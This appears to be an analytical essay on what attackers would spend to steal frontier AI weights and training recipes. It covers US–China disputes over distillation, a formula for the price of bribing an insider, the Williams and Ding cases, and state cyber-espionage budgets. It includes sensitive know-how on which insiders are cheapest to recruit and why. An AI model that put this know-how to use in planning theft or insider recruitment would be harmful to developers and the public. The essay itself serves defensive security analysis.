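More recently, American officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, but the government's first steps carried no penalties. In an April 2026 memo, the White House promised to share intelligence with developers and help them defend themselves, but it announced no sanctions, The Next Web reported. The State Department also sent Beijing a formal protest. Lawfare mocked this as "a strongly worded letter" and predicted that the American measures wouldn't stop companies for which the technology was so important.

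Officials then made stronger threats. After the accusation against Moonshot AI in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). By mid-October, the government had not added any of the six companies named in the September advisory to the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

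Congress was considering several bills:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have officials identify companies that distil American models and vote on blacklisting them, and would let the president block their assets, as IAPS explains. A House committee advanced it in April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging its passage in mid-November.
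- The China FIREWALL Act would bar the federal government from using Chinese models or software built on them.
- The AI Cyber Defense Act would have a federal agency write voluntary standards for preventing distillation.

Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the last bill, told Johnson (2026), for *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China can stay six to twelve months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend" by copying. This is a politician's estimate, but if he's right, a company that would otherwise spend $1 billion on research saves at least $900 million. If the chance of punishment were one in five, the penalty would have to exceed $4.5 billion to make copying unprofitable.

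The measures that did take effect in the autumn weren't formal punishments for distillation. On 19 October the government published an order telling 102 federal agencies to stop using DeepSeek's products. The order responded to fears about federal data reaching China, and TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the underlying order to late July, before the September advisory. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports no public sign that any agency had been using DeepSeek in its working systems, so the company may have lost almost no sales.

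In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the department cited a high risk of diversion to China. The requirement could slow Chinese developers that rely on overseas computing. Moonshot expects that losing all of its overseas computing would lengthen the gap between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or longer, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its newest model would then be at least six months old on average, instead of three.

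But the chip rule adds little to the *R* of any single operation, because it restricts Chinese companies whether or not they distil. It may even make copying more attractive, since a company with fewer chips needs other people's research more.

Developers' own defences seem to have had a more direct effect. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text that distillers could extract from its models by 90% to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also began charging for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. The Business Times reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The *T* part of the formula covers this effect, in which the companies drew attention to themselves and their access got worse.

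Chinese developers are still using American models' output, and in increasingly sophisticated ways, Reuters found after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Some of those documents presumably predate the September accusations, so the review is weak evidence about whether the accusations had any effect.

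### China's warnings

Chen and Li reported that China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry repeated the warning in November over the chip rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

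China has carried out such threats before. In June 2026 it imposed export and procurement restrictions on 56 American entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes the restrictions as a likely response to the Pentagon adding Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and others to its list of Chinese military companies.

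These warnings lower *R* for Chinese firms because they make it riskier for the US to impose penalties. The administration's reluctance to blacklist DeepSeek in June suggests that the risk of retaliation affects its decisions. A company in a country that couldn't retaliate would have more reason to fear penalties for the same theft.

### Would frontier weights be different?

Stealing the weights of a leading model might provoke a much stronger response than earlier espionage did. American officials describe AI as a contest they must win. Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". A government that believes this could treat a theft of weights as an attack on its security and respond with broad sanctions or sabotage. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish a stolen American model, partly because revealing the theft would hurt it diplomatically.

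The opposing view is that states have rarely suffered much for espionage, which nearly all of them practise, and that a careful thief can keep the theft secret. The record since 2014 mostly supports this. The United States charged officers it couldn't arrest, left sanctions powers unused for years, and held back from blacklisting companies when relations with China were at stake. It has also imposed so many restrictions on China that it has fewer left to threaten.

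The earlier example of the agency shows how much depends on the response. If the weights are worth $1 billion to the agency and it has a one in five chance of getting them, its expected gain is $200 million.

| Response if attributed | *H* | *R* at a 50% chance of discovery | Break-even budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50 million | $150 million |
| Sanctions, expulsions and retaliation as before | $150 million | $95 million | $105 million |
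| Treated as an attack on national security | $5 billion | $1.55 billion | None |

The theft is no longer worthwhile once *H* exceeds $500 million. But if the agency could cut the chance of discovery to 5%, *R* would be only $155 million even with a $5 billion response, and the agency could still spend up to $45 million. A threat of severe retaliation therefore deters a state only if the developer has a good chance of noticing the theft.

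A developer deciding how much to spend on security shouldn't rely on the stronger response. No government has yet had to respond to a confirmed theft of frontier weights, and an attacker that expects to stay hidden will put *R* closer to the lower figures.

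## The price of recruiting an insider

An attacker who recruits one of the developer's employees passes part of the risk to that person, who will usually want something in return. Whatever the attacker pays is part of *C* in the break-even rule. AI companies pay their best researchers very well, but high pay raises the bribe an employee would want only if the employee thinks there is a real chance of getting caught.

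### The least an employee would accept

An employee who cared only about the average outcome would agree to hand over an asset if

*(1 − q)A ≥ qL + m*

where *A* is the payment, *q* is the chance of getting caught as the employee sees it, *L* is what the employee would then lose in earnings and freedom, and *m* is the employee's reluctance, expressed in money. The condition assumes that anyone who gets caught also loses the payment, which is why 1 − *q* multiplies *A*.

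Suppose a researcher has $25 million to lose, sees a 20% chance of getting caught and feels no reluctance. The expected loss is $5 million, but the payment has to be at least $6.25 million because the researcher has only an 80% chance of keeping it.

When *m* is zero, the lowest acceptable payment is *L* multiplied by the odds of getting caught, *q ÷ (1 − q)*. The losses in this table are illustrative.

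| Loss if caught (*L*) | *q* = 1% | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $53,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| $5 million | $51,000 | $263,000 | $1.25 million | $5 million |
| $25 million | $253,000 | $1.3 million | $6.25 million | $25 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $5.3 million | $25 million | $100 million |

Bribing the researcher with $25 million to lose might therefore cost $253,000 or $25 million, depending only on how likely the researcher thinks that loss is. Even an analyst who knows exactly what a developer pays its staff can't estimate the cost of a bribe to within a factor of ten.

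Better detection is a much cheaper deterrent than higher pay. If the researcher's estimate of *q* rises from 5% to 20%, the lowest acceptable payment rises from $1.3 million to $6.25 million. To get the same result with *q* at 5%, the developer would have to raise *L* to about $119 million for everybody with access. Better detection raises the lowest acceptable payment only if staff know about it, although secret monitoring may still catch a thief.

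Most people would presumably refuse any offer, so for them *m* is so large that its exact value doesn't matter. For the rest it could be modest or even negative. A reluctance of $2 million would raise the researcher's price from $6.25 million to $8.75 million. Someone who would give up $5 million to harm the company would hand over the asset for nothing.

The condition also assumes that people value a gamble at its average payoff, which few do when their freedom is at stake. The figures in the table are too low for a researcher who is already rich and has little use for another $6 million but a lot to fear from prison. Someone with urgent debts might accept less.

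If the attacker pays the $6.25 million only when the researcher delivers the asset and isn't caught, it pays four times out of five. Its expected cost is therefore $5 million, the same as the researcher's expected loss.

Paying an insider may still be worthwhile, because an insider can make success far more likely. The rival firm that could gain $50 million from a stolen model had a break-even budget of $8 million at a one in five chance of success. At a four in five chance, its budget would be $38 million. Its risk cost would probably rise too, since an employee who gets caught can name the buyer. But that cost would have to rise by $30 million to cancel the gain.

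### Stars, ordinary staff and contractors

The pay packages that make headlines are a poor guide to what an attacker would have to pay an insider. They go to a small number of star researchers, but many other people at a developer have access to valuable material.

*L* also differs from pay because it includes only what the person would lose by getting caught. Take an engineer who earns $800,000 a year in salary and shares, expects to stay for five years, and could earn $200,000 a year elsewhere after a conviction. The lost earnings come to $3 million. If the engineer would pay another $2 million to stay out of prison, *L* is $5 million. Money from shares the engineer has already sold counts only if a court would take it.

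An engineer who is about to resign has far less to lose. They will give up the five years of high pay whether or not they are caught, so *L* might be little more than the $2 million for prison plus the value of the next job. At a 5% chance of getting caught, the lowest payment they would accept drops from $263,000 to about $105,000. High pay is therefore a weak protection in the last weeks of a job.

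Contractors and suppliers don't usually share in a developer's success, so they may have less to lose than its own engineers. A contractor who would lose $1 million if caught, and who has a 5% chance of being caught, might accept $53,000. One of the outsiders who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly worked for a contractor, though a contractor who can query a model may not have access to its weights.

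An attacker needs only one insider, so the price that matters is the lowest that anyone with access would accept. Cottier and colleagues counted 284 contributors to GPT-4. If each had a 1% chance of being willing to sell for under $100,000, there would be a 94% chance that at least one was willing. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. This supports Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' recommendation to divide up knowledge so that fewer people hold all of it.

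A large developer may still be hard to bribe. The attacker doesn't know who the willing person is, and at those odds would expect about a hundred refusals for each acceptance. Anyone who refuses could report the approach. Many known insiders spared the buyer this problem by approaching the buyer themselves.

### What a Russian broker paid Peter Williams

Peter Williams was an executive, and later general manager, at Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. He had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. In April 2022 he contacted Operation Zero, the Russian broker that the United States later sanctioned, and over three years he sold it eight components stolen from Trenchant.

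Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives several of the prices a broker agreed to pay the executive, based on court records. The first contract was for about $240,000, one from December 2023 was for $2 million, and the last, in June 2025, was for $500,000. In total, the broker promised more than $4 million, or about $500,000 per component. The broker paid part of the price after checking that a tool worked and the rest later if it kept working, so the court records confirm only that the executive received more than $1.3 million.

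An insider should discount promises like these. If Williams received nothing beyond the confirmed amount, he collected about a third of what the contracts offered. He could not realistically have sued over a missed payment, and a buyer in Russia had little to fear from a foreign seller's complaints.

Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. That is about 27 times the money he is known to have received and almost nine times what he was promised in the contracts. The loss figure is less certain than the payments. According to Zero Day, it is unclear where the $35 million figure came from, although Williams told the FBI that at least two of the tools represented a loss of about that size. His lawyer complained that the defence had too little chance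 to question the company's account of its losses.

Even if the true loss was only half as large, the insider's price was a poor measure of the damage, and probably of the tools' value to the buyer. The broker could sell the same tool to several customers, and Williams once noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians.

Williams's $2 million contract was in line with a reward that the broker had advertised publicly three months earlier, and nothing suggests that he set his prices by weighing what he stood to lose. Hacking tools have an established market in which sellers can look up the going rate. Nobody advertises a price for frontier weights, so an employee and a buyer would have to settle on a price between the least the employee would accept and the most the asset was worth to the buyer. For the researcher and the rival firm, that range is $6.25 million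 to nearly $50 million.

The last sale is the hardest to explain with any sensible estimate of *q*. By June 2025 Williams knew that the FBI was investigating the thefts, and he met its agents days after sending the code. If he had $5 million to lose and no reluctance to sell, a $500,000 sale was worthwhile only if it raised his chance of getting caught by less than about 9 percentage points.

He may well have believed that. Trenchant had learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it had Williams oversee the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no intrusion into the company's secure network, and it dismissed another employee, who denies stealing anything. Someone who has already sold several tools may also think one more adds little risk, which would make each later sale cheaper for the buyer.

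He was wrong about the risk, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery. The forfeiture is consistent with the assumption that an insider who gets caught also loses the payment.

Williams held a senior position and had a lot to lose, but he still sold, at prices many criminal groups could afford. On RAND's scale, a criminal syndicate can spend up to $1 million on an operation, which would cover the first and last of those contracts together. This is a single case, and we know about it because he was caught, so it doesn't show that AI staff would sell for similar amounts.

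### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

In the closest case in AI, prosecutors could not show that the insider was bribed. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres that train its AI models. From May 2022 he copied confidential documents to a personal account. They described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This know-how is closer to a training recipe than to model weights.

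The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. Ding uploaded more than 14,000 pages in all, according to The Wire China, which followed the trial. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone. An expert witness for the defence thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Although the witness was working for Ding, the opinion fits what is known about how hard it is to copy complex technology from documents.

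Ding wanted a better career. He had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020, and at least one company had turned him down for lack of experience. In June 2022 a small Beijing company called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. That was roughly $168,000 a year, which was not an especially high salary for a Silicon Valley engineer. Stock may have mattered more to him than salary. The indictment alleged that potential investors heard he owned 20% of the company's stock, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

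In messages quoted by The Wire China, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell colleagues about Google's internal library and say whether confidentiality rules applied to it. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not what a person knew after leaving the job. A buyer like this might pay nothing extra for the secrets, because they come with an employee whose salary it would have paid anyway.

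Ding and the chairman tried to raise $5 million to $8 million for an AI computing project, but the investors they met, including Sequoia's Chinese arm, declined. Ding then left to found his own company, Zhisuan, which the start-up programme MiraclePlus accepted. MiraclePlus invests a standard $300,000 for a 7% stake, which values the whole company at about $4.3 million. If Ding had kept the other 93%, his share would have been worth about $4 million on paper. That is roughly what the Russian broker promised Williams, but Ding could have turned his share into money only by building a successful business.

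An official at a Shanghai state-owned company also told Ding that the company would invest 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, if MiraclePlus's founder took part. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai as well. A state that wants foreign technology can reward people through investments and grants like these without buying documents, and the recipients may not think of the money as payment for theft.

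Ding also had less to lose than his position at Google suggests. He resigned in December 2023 and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his house the day before the flight. If he had left in time, he would have lost little from an American conviction beyond the freedom to return.

His chance of getting caught must have looked low for most of that period. Google's security staff noticed some of his uploads in early December 2023 and questioned him, but closed the matter after he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. They learned the rest later that month, 19 months after the first uploads, when somebody outside Google told them about his presentation at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing, where his slides advertised his Google experience. He might not have been caught if he had kept a lower profile.

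Ding was convicted in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He ruled that the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

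Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He was also fined $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), or $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that his lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss. By October he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

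An employee who expected Ding's sentence would not be much deterred. If the employee values a year of freedom at $1 million, the prison term and the payments add up to about $1.2 million. At a 20% chance of getting caught, a payment of $300,000 would make up for that risk. This estimate leaves out lost earnings, and courts can be much harsher, as Williams's sentence for selling government hacking tools to a Russian broker shows. A thief who sold frontier weights to a foreign state should therefore not count on a sentence as light as Ding's.

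### When money is a poor predictor

Ding's case is hard to use for pricing an insider because the reward he hoped for was mostly future success that he would have to create himself. Other motives are even harder to price. An employee who believes that everyone, or another country, should have access to powerful AI may take no money, and neither may one who feels cheated of credit or promotion. Employees with either motive have a negative *m*, and no salary that a developer is likely to offer will reliably outweigh it.

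Coercion also changes the calculation by making refusal risky as well. Someone who fears for relatives abroad weighs the danger of getting caught against the danger to those relatives. The attacker may therefore pay very little, and high salaries don't protect against this kind of threat.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty security specialists at a May 2025 workshop on protecting training recipes. The specialists consistently ranked human intelligence, which means getting secrets from or through people, as the highest-priority threat. Bribery is only one of seven methods the study lists in that category. The others include extortion, placing a candidate in a job, and exploiting former employees.

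Some of the leaks that worried the experts have no price because they involve no sale. Employees can accidentally give away sensitive information in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Participants said that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call. The employee in such a case sees no risk and expects no reward, so the payment condition doesn't apply.

This ranking reflects 20 people's judgement about which threats deserve attention. It doesn't measure how often insiders steal recipes or what attackers pay them. It also applies less well to weights, which nobody can memorise or pass on in conversation. An employee would have to take the file, and would probably expect a higher *q* and ask for more money.

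There is also a limit to what a rival firm would pay in a bribe, because it can often hire the person instead. Paying a researcher $2 million a year above their current salary for three years would cost $6 million, about the same as the $6.25 million bribe. The firm would get three years of work as well as whatever the researcher remembers, and it would avoid most of the risk as long as the new employee brought no files, unlike Hytera's engineers, who brought thousands. A foreign intelligence service or a company under sanctions can't make that offer to someone who wants to stay in California, so it has more reason to pay a bribe.

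## What states have spent on espionage and might spend on AI

Bribes are a small part of what intelligence services spend. Most of the money goes to permanent staff, tools and access to foreign networks, and governments rarely publish the amounts. The few figures available from leaks, budget requests and testimony show that a large state could afford a $1 billion operation, but not that any state has spent that much to steal one secret.

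### Where RAND's figures come from

RAND gives several figures to show how heavily states invest in hacking. One is that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to a classified budget that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, which carries the Washington Post's report on the leak, says the agencies count an operation as offensive if it aims to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or computers. They call breaking in to collect information "exploitation". The 231 operations were therefore mostly not thefts, and the agencies probably spied far more often than that.

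RAND also says that the Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. This was a budget request the White House sent to Congress in March 2019. The trade publication C4ISRNET (2019) describes the money as support for offensive operations, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2019) say it covered defensive ones too.

RAND adds another $2.6 billion for training, which can't be right if the budget categories are separate. The whole cyber request was $9.6 billion, including $5.4 billion for protecting the department's own networks. That $5.4 billion, the training money and the earlier $3.7 billion add up to $11.7 billion, so most of the training money must already be counted in the other two sums.

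A smaller item in the same request is a better guide to the cost of an operation. The department wanted $2 billion for 133 standing teams, or about $15 million per team a year. That is more than the $10 million RAND allows for a whole OC4 operation, although some of these teams do defensive or support work.

RAND's figure for North Korea, $400 million to $800 million a year, is the weakest. Its source is the BBC's *North Korean hackers 'could kill', warns key defector*, a 2015 interview with Kim Heung-Kwang, a former computer science professor. He estimated that the country spent 10% to 20% of its military budget on online operations, but the article gives no dollar amount. RAND's range implies a military budget of about $4 billion. Kim left North Korea in 2004, and said he knew about the programme from regular contact with people there. He also put its staff at about 6,000, which would mean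 $67,000 to $133,000 per person a year. That seems high for a country with very low wages, though it may include equipment and the cost of working abroad.

Dividing $3.7 billion by 231 gives $16 million, which is not a reliable estimate of what an operation costs. The two numbers are nine years apart and describe different agencies, and the money also pays for defence.

### Four programmes and operations

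Evidence about particular programmes is better, though only some of it includes costs. The table converts past sums into today's money using American consumer prices, which have risen by roughly 40% since 2013 and 50% since the late 2000s.

| Programme or operation | Aim | Duration | Cost at the time | Cost today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE (United States) | Control of machines in foreign networks | Continuing; figures for fiscal 2013 | $652 million a year | About $900 million a year | Strong: leaked budget |
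| SIGINT Enabling (United States) | Access to communications for many operations | Continuing; figures for fiscal 2013 | $119 million a year from one budget account | About $170 million a year | Strong but partial: leaked budget |
| SolarWinds (attributed to Russia) | Spying on governments and companies | About 14 months undetected | Not known | Perhaps $4 million to $120 million in wages | Weak: inferred from a victim's estimate of staff |
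| Stuxnet (attributed to the United States and Israel) | Sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment | Several years, with attacks in 2009 and 2010 | Reportedly $1 billion to $2 billion | About $1.5 billion to $3 billion | Weak: second-hand and disputed |

GENIE was the NSA's main programme for breaking into foreign computers and leaving hidden software, known as implants, on them. The agency expected to control at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013, which works out at under $8,000 each for that year. It also spent $25.1 million buying software flaws from private companies, equal to 4% of GENIE's budget. Adding up the market prices of an attacker's tools would therefore miss nearly all of the NSA's spending on these operations.

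GENIE had a staff of 1,870 and cost about $350,000 per person a year, including equipment, or nearly $500,000 in today's money. At that rate, 100 people working for a year would cost almost $50 million, about five times RAND's limit for an OC4 operation. A thousand people working for two years would cost about $1 billion, which matches RAND's limit for OC5. RAND's figure for OC5 is therefore a plausible full cost, unlike its figure for OC4.

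In the SolarWinds operation, hackers tampered with updates to widely used network management software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, according to *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the director of the RAND centre that produced the study of model weights. The hackers chose more than 200 of those organisations, including Microsoft and several American government departments, for further spying, and controlled each of these intrusions by hand.

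Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in February 2021 that at least a thousand engineers had worked on the operation. Microsoft estimated that number from the work required for the engineering steps it had seen, according to Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021). Smith didn't say how long each person worked. If the thousand engineers earned $50,000 a year and spent a month each on the operation, their wages came to about $4 million. If they earned $100,000 a year and worked for all 14 months, the total was about $117 million.

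The estimate may be too high, because a company looks less careless if it took a thousand skilled people to break in. The heads of SolarWinds and FireEye, another victim, also testified at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). But even if the operation cost $117 million, that is less than $600,000 for each of the 200 chosen targets. A state can gain a lot of access for a modest sum per target if one intrusion gets it into many organisations.

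Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the only case here with a reported cost above $1 billion. The figure comes from a Dutch newspaper investigation published in January 2024. Slashdot's *Water Pump Used To Get $1 Billion Stuxnet Malware* quotes a report that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told one of the newspaper's sources that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop. Well-known malware researchers Mikko Hypponen and Costin Raiu disputed this, according to SC Media. The security writer Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, found the number hard to take seriously without an explanation of how it was calculated.

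Even if the figure is right, it is a poor guide to the cost of stealing weights. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, the Cornell University researcher Slayton (2017) argues that Stuxnet's main expense was intelligence. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of how Iran ran its centrifuges, and engineers often carry such knowledge in their heads. She says breaking into information systems, by contrast, costs relatively little. Stealing weights is closer to that case, because a thief needs to copy a file rather than work out how to make a machine fail.

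Stuxnet's designers also paid heavily to disguise the damage as ordinary breakdowns. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Ralph Langner, an expert on industrial control systems, who estimated that well over half of the development cost went on hiding the attack, including building a working copy of part of the Iranian plant. Someone who steals weights in secret would also have to pay for concealment, but wouldn't need to build a copy of a uranium plant.

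### What one more operation costs

Each additional operation costs a state little because many operations share the same tools, staff and access. For example, an NSA budget document (2013) lists $363 million over three fiscal years, from one account alone, for the SIGINT Enabling project, and the access it gained could serve many operations. States can also acquire some capabilities without buying them. Nevo points out in his interview that Chinese regulations require researchers and companies to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers.

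Suppose a state spends $500 million on a capability that serves 100 operations, and each operation costs another $2 million. There are three ways to state the cost of one operation:

| Measure | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | The extra $2 million | $2 million |
| Average cost | $500 million ÷ 100 + $2 million | $7 million |
| Cost to a newcomer | $500 million + $2 million | $502 million |

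Now suppose the state has a one in five chance of stealing an asset worth $30 million, with a risk cost of $1 million. The expected gain is $6 million before costs. After subtracting the risk cost and the marginal cost of the operation, the state would expect to net $3 million. It would expect to lose $2 million if it used the average cost instead, and a newcomer would expect to lose nearly half a billion. The state should go ahead, because it has already spent the $500 million and can't get it back by declining.

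This reasoning has a limit, however. Every operation risks exposing the shared capability. If the capability still has $250 million of useful life left and the operation has a 2% chance of ruining it, that adds $5 million to the risk cost. The operation now loses $2 million, exactly as it did at average cost. States therefore have reason to save their best tools for valuable targets, and a cheap operation that uses rare access isn't really cheap. (An operation that relies on ordinary, replaceable tools avoids most of this cost.)

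A state deciding whether to build the capability at all has to weigh the full $700 million, not the marginal cost of one operation, against the value of all 100 operations together. A government that wanted only a set of frontier weights would have to justify almost the whole sum from that one theft, so smaller states are more likely to buy stolen material or bribe an insider.

### Predictions for frontier AI

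Nearly all published predictions of what a state might spend to steal frontier AI use RAND's figure of $1 billion, which measures what a state could spend rather than what the AI is worth.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025 in which China steals the leading American model in early 2027. It adopts RAND's five budgets but adds a deadline, so that a developer meets each security level only if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal its weights within two months. The deadline is sensible because a stolen model loses its value quickly, but it isn't obvious that the budgets should stay the same. An OC4 operation that spends $10 million evenly over a year spends only $1.7 million in two months. It can use the full budget for a two-month theft only if it can prepare beforehand or spend much faster.

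Dean also reports polls of people who attended workshops on AI security. In November 2024, 21 of 27 agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and only two disagreed. In a smaller poll two months later, ten participants put the chance that the American government would discover such a theft within a month at 47%. These answers give rough guesses at *p* and *d*. The polls did not cover what a state would pay, and the only sum in the questions, a budget of more than $100 billion, is for defence. Attendees are also more likely than other experts to think the threat is serious.

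*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses RAND's attacker, with the same $1 billion and thousand people, but says more about the motive. It is a draft from a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to withstand the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The draft mainly considers a developer close to automating its own research, when a model's value would come increasingly from research inside the company and less from customers. It argues that rival states would then have strong incentives either to acquire the model or to stop others from having it.

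That argument is about *V*, and it agrees with Banerjee's view that unreleased models are worth the most. But Thiergart and colleagues don't put a price on the motive, and their attacker's budget stays the same when the target is more valuable. An attacker who wants to stop a rival from having the model might not need to steal anything, because sabotage would be enough.

Agreement among these three works is weak evidence that the $1 billion figure is right, because two of them took it from the first. The task force and RAND also consulted some of the same people. Both thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud.

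The nearest thing to a valuation comes from *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, in which Nevo says a thief would avoid at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and probably much more in talent and infrastructure. This figure is a replacement cost. He also thought that stealing a model might put an attacker years ahead. But open-weight models are four to ten months behind the frontier, so "years" would apply only to an attacker who couldn't use those models or who stole something far ahead of them.

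### What "top priority" means

RAND calls its largest class "top-priority operations", and people who use the scale disagree about what the term means. It could mean stealing the weights is among a government's most important goals of any kind, comparable with staying in power. It could also mean the theft is a leading goal for the country's spies, or only one of the most important cyber operations of the year.

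RAND's definition supports the narrowest of these readings, since it refers to the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most. A government that considered AI theft as important as its own survival would spend more than $1 billion on it. The US request for national defence in the 2020 fiscal year was $750 billion, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and $1 billion is about 0.13% of that.

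Intelligence agencies use the phrase "top-priority" more loosely. According to the budget that Snowden leaked, nearly three-quarters of the 231 offensive operations in 2011, or about 170, were against top-priority targets. At $1 billion each, they would have cost more than three times the leaked budget's 2013 total of $52.6 billion, which excludes the separate military intelligence budget. So even if a state has made AI companies a top-priority target, it may not spend anything close to RAND's limit on one of them.

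### A share of the state's own AI spending

An analyst can get a figure that doesn't depend on RAND by starting with what a state already spends on AI research. Suppose a country spends *E* a year, and a stolen model would move its research forward by *m* months. The theft then replaces about *m* ÷ 12 of a year's spending. With a chance of success *p*, the expected gain is

*p × (m ÷ 12) × E*

If the theft and setup take two months, a four-month lead leaves two useful months and a seven-month lead leaves five. With a one-in-five chance of success, the expected gain is 3.3% of *E* for the four-month lead and 8.3% for the seven-month lead.

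| Research spending (*E*) | Two months gained | Five months gained |
|---|---|---|
| $357 million (MiniMax and Z.ai's research computing over a year) | $12 million | $30 million |
| $9 billion (about OpenAI's research computing in 2025) | $300 million | $750 million |
| $50 billion (a hypothetical national programme) | $1.7 billion | $4.2 billion |

The state still has to subtract its risk cost. If that cost is the $95 million from the earlier example of an intelligence agency, a state with a research effort as large as OpenAI's could spend between $205 million and $655 million. Its expected gain would reach $1 billion only if it spent $12 billion to $30 billion a year on research.

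For China, the answer depends heavily on what *E* includes. The two companies in the first row are a small part of the country's effort, which also includes Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and government laboratories. Adding every data centre built for AI would give a much larger total, but many of them serve customers and would still be needed after a model was stolen. An analyst should count only the research that the theft would save, so a headline figure for a country's AI investment will usually be far too high.

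The method also values a month of research at what it costs, so it would undervalue a breakthrough that money couldn't otherwise buy. It also gives a value of zero for a country with no AI research, although that country's army or intelligence service might badly want a model that it could never build. A country that spends more is likely to be closer to the frontier, so *m* should fall as *E* rises. The $4.2 billion in the table therefore probably combines a very large programme with a bigger gain than such a programme could get from theft.

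Even so, this approach is better than choosing a percentage that sounds reasonable, because the analyst has to state how many months the theft would save, and others can dispute that estimate.

### Why a valuable model may not attract large spending

All these calculations give an upper limit on spending, and attackers may spend far less. Slayton concluded that the perceived benefits of the Stuxnet attack greatly exceeded its costs, so the attackers seem to have spent much less than they thought it was worth. The Soviet Union likewise budgeted tens or hundreds of thousands of roubles for requests that could save it millions.

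Access to AI companies may well be cheap. In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants worried that many developers still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up, while the strategic value of their weights was growing. In 2025, Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important training secrets. He expected the leading American developer to reach RAND's third security level for its weights by the end of 2026. If that forecast was right, a standard state operation costing up to $10 million would have a realistic chance of success today, and a state would have little reason to spend a hundred times as much.

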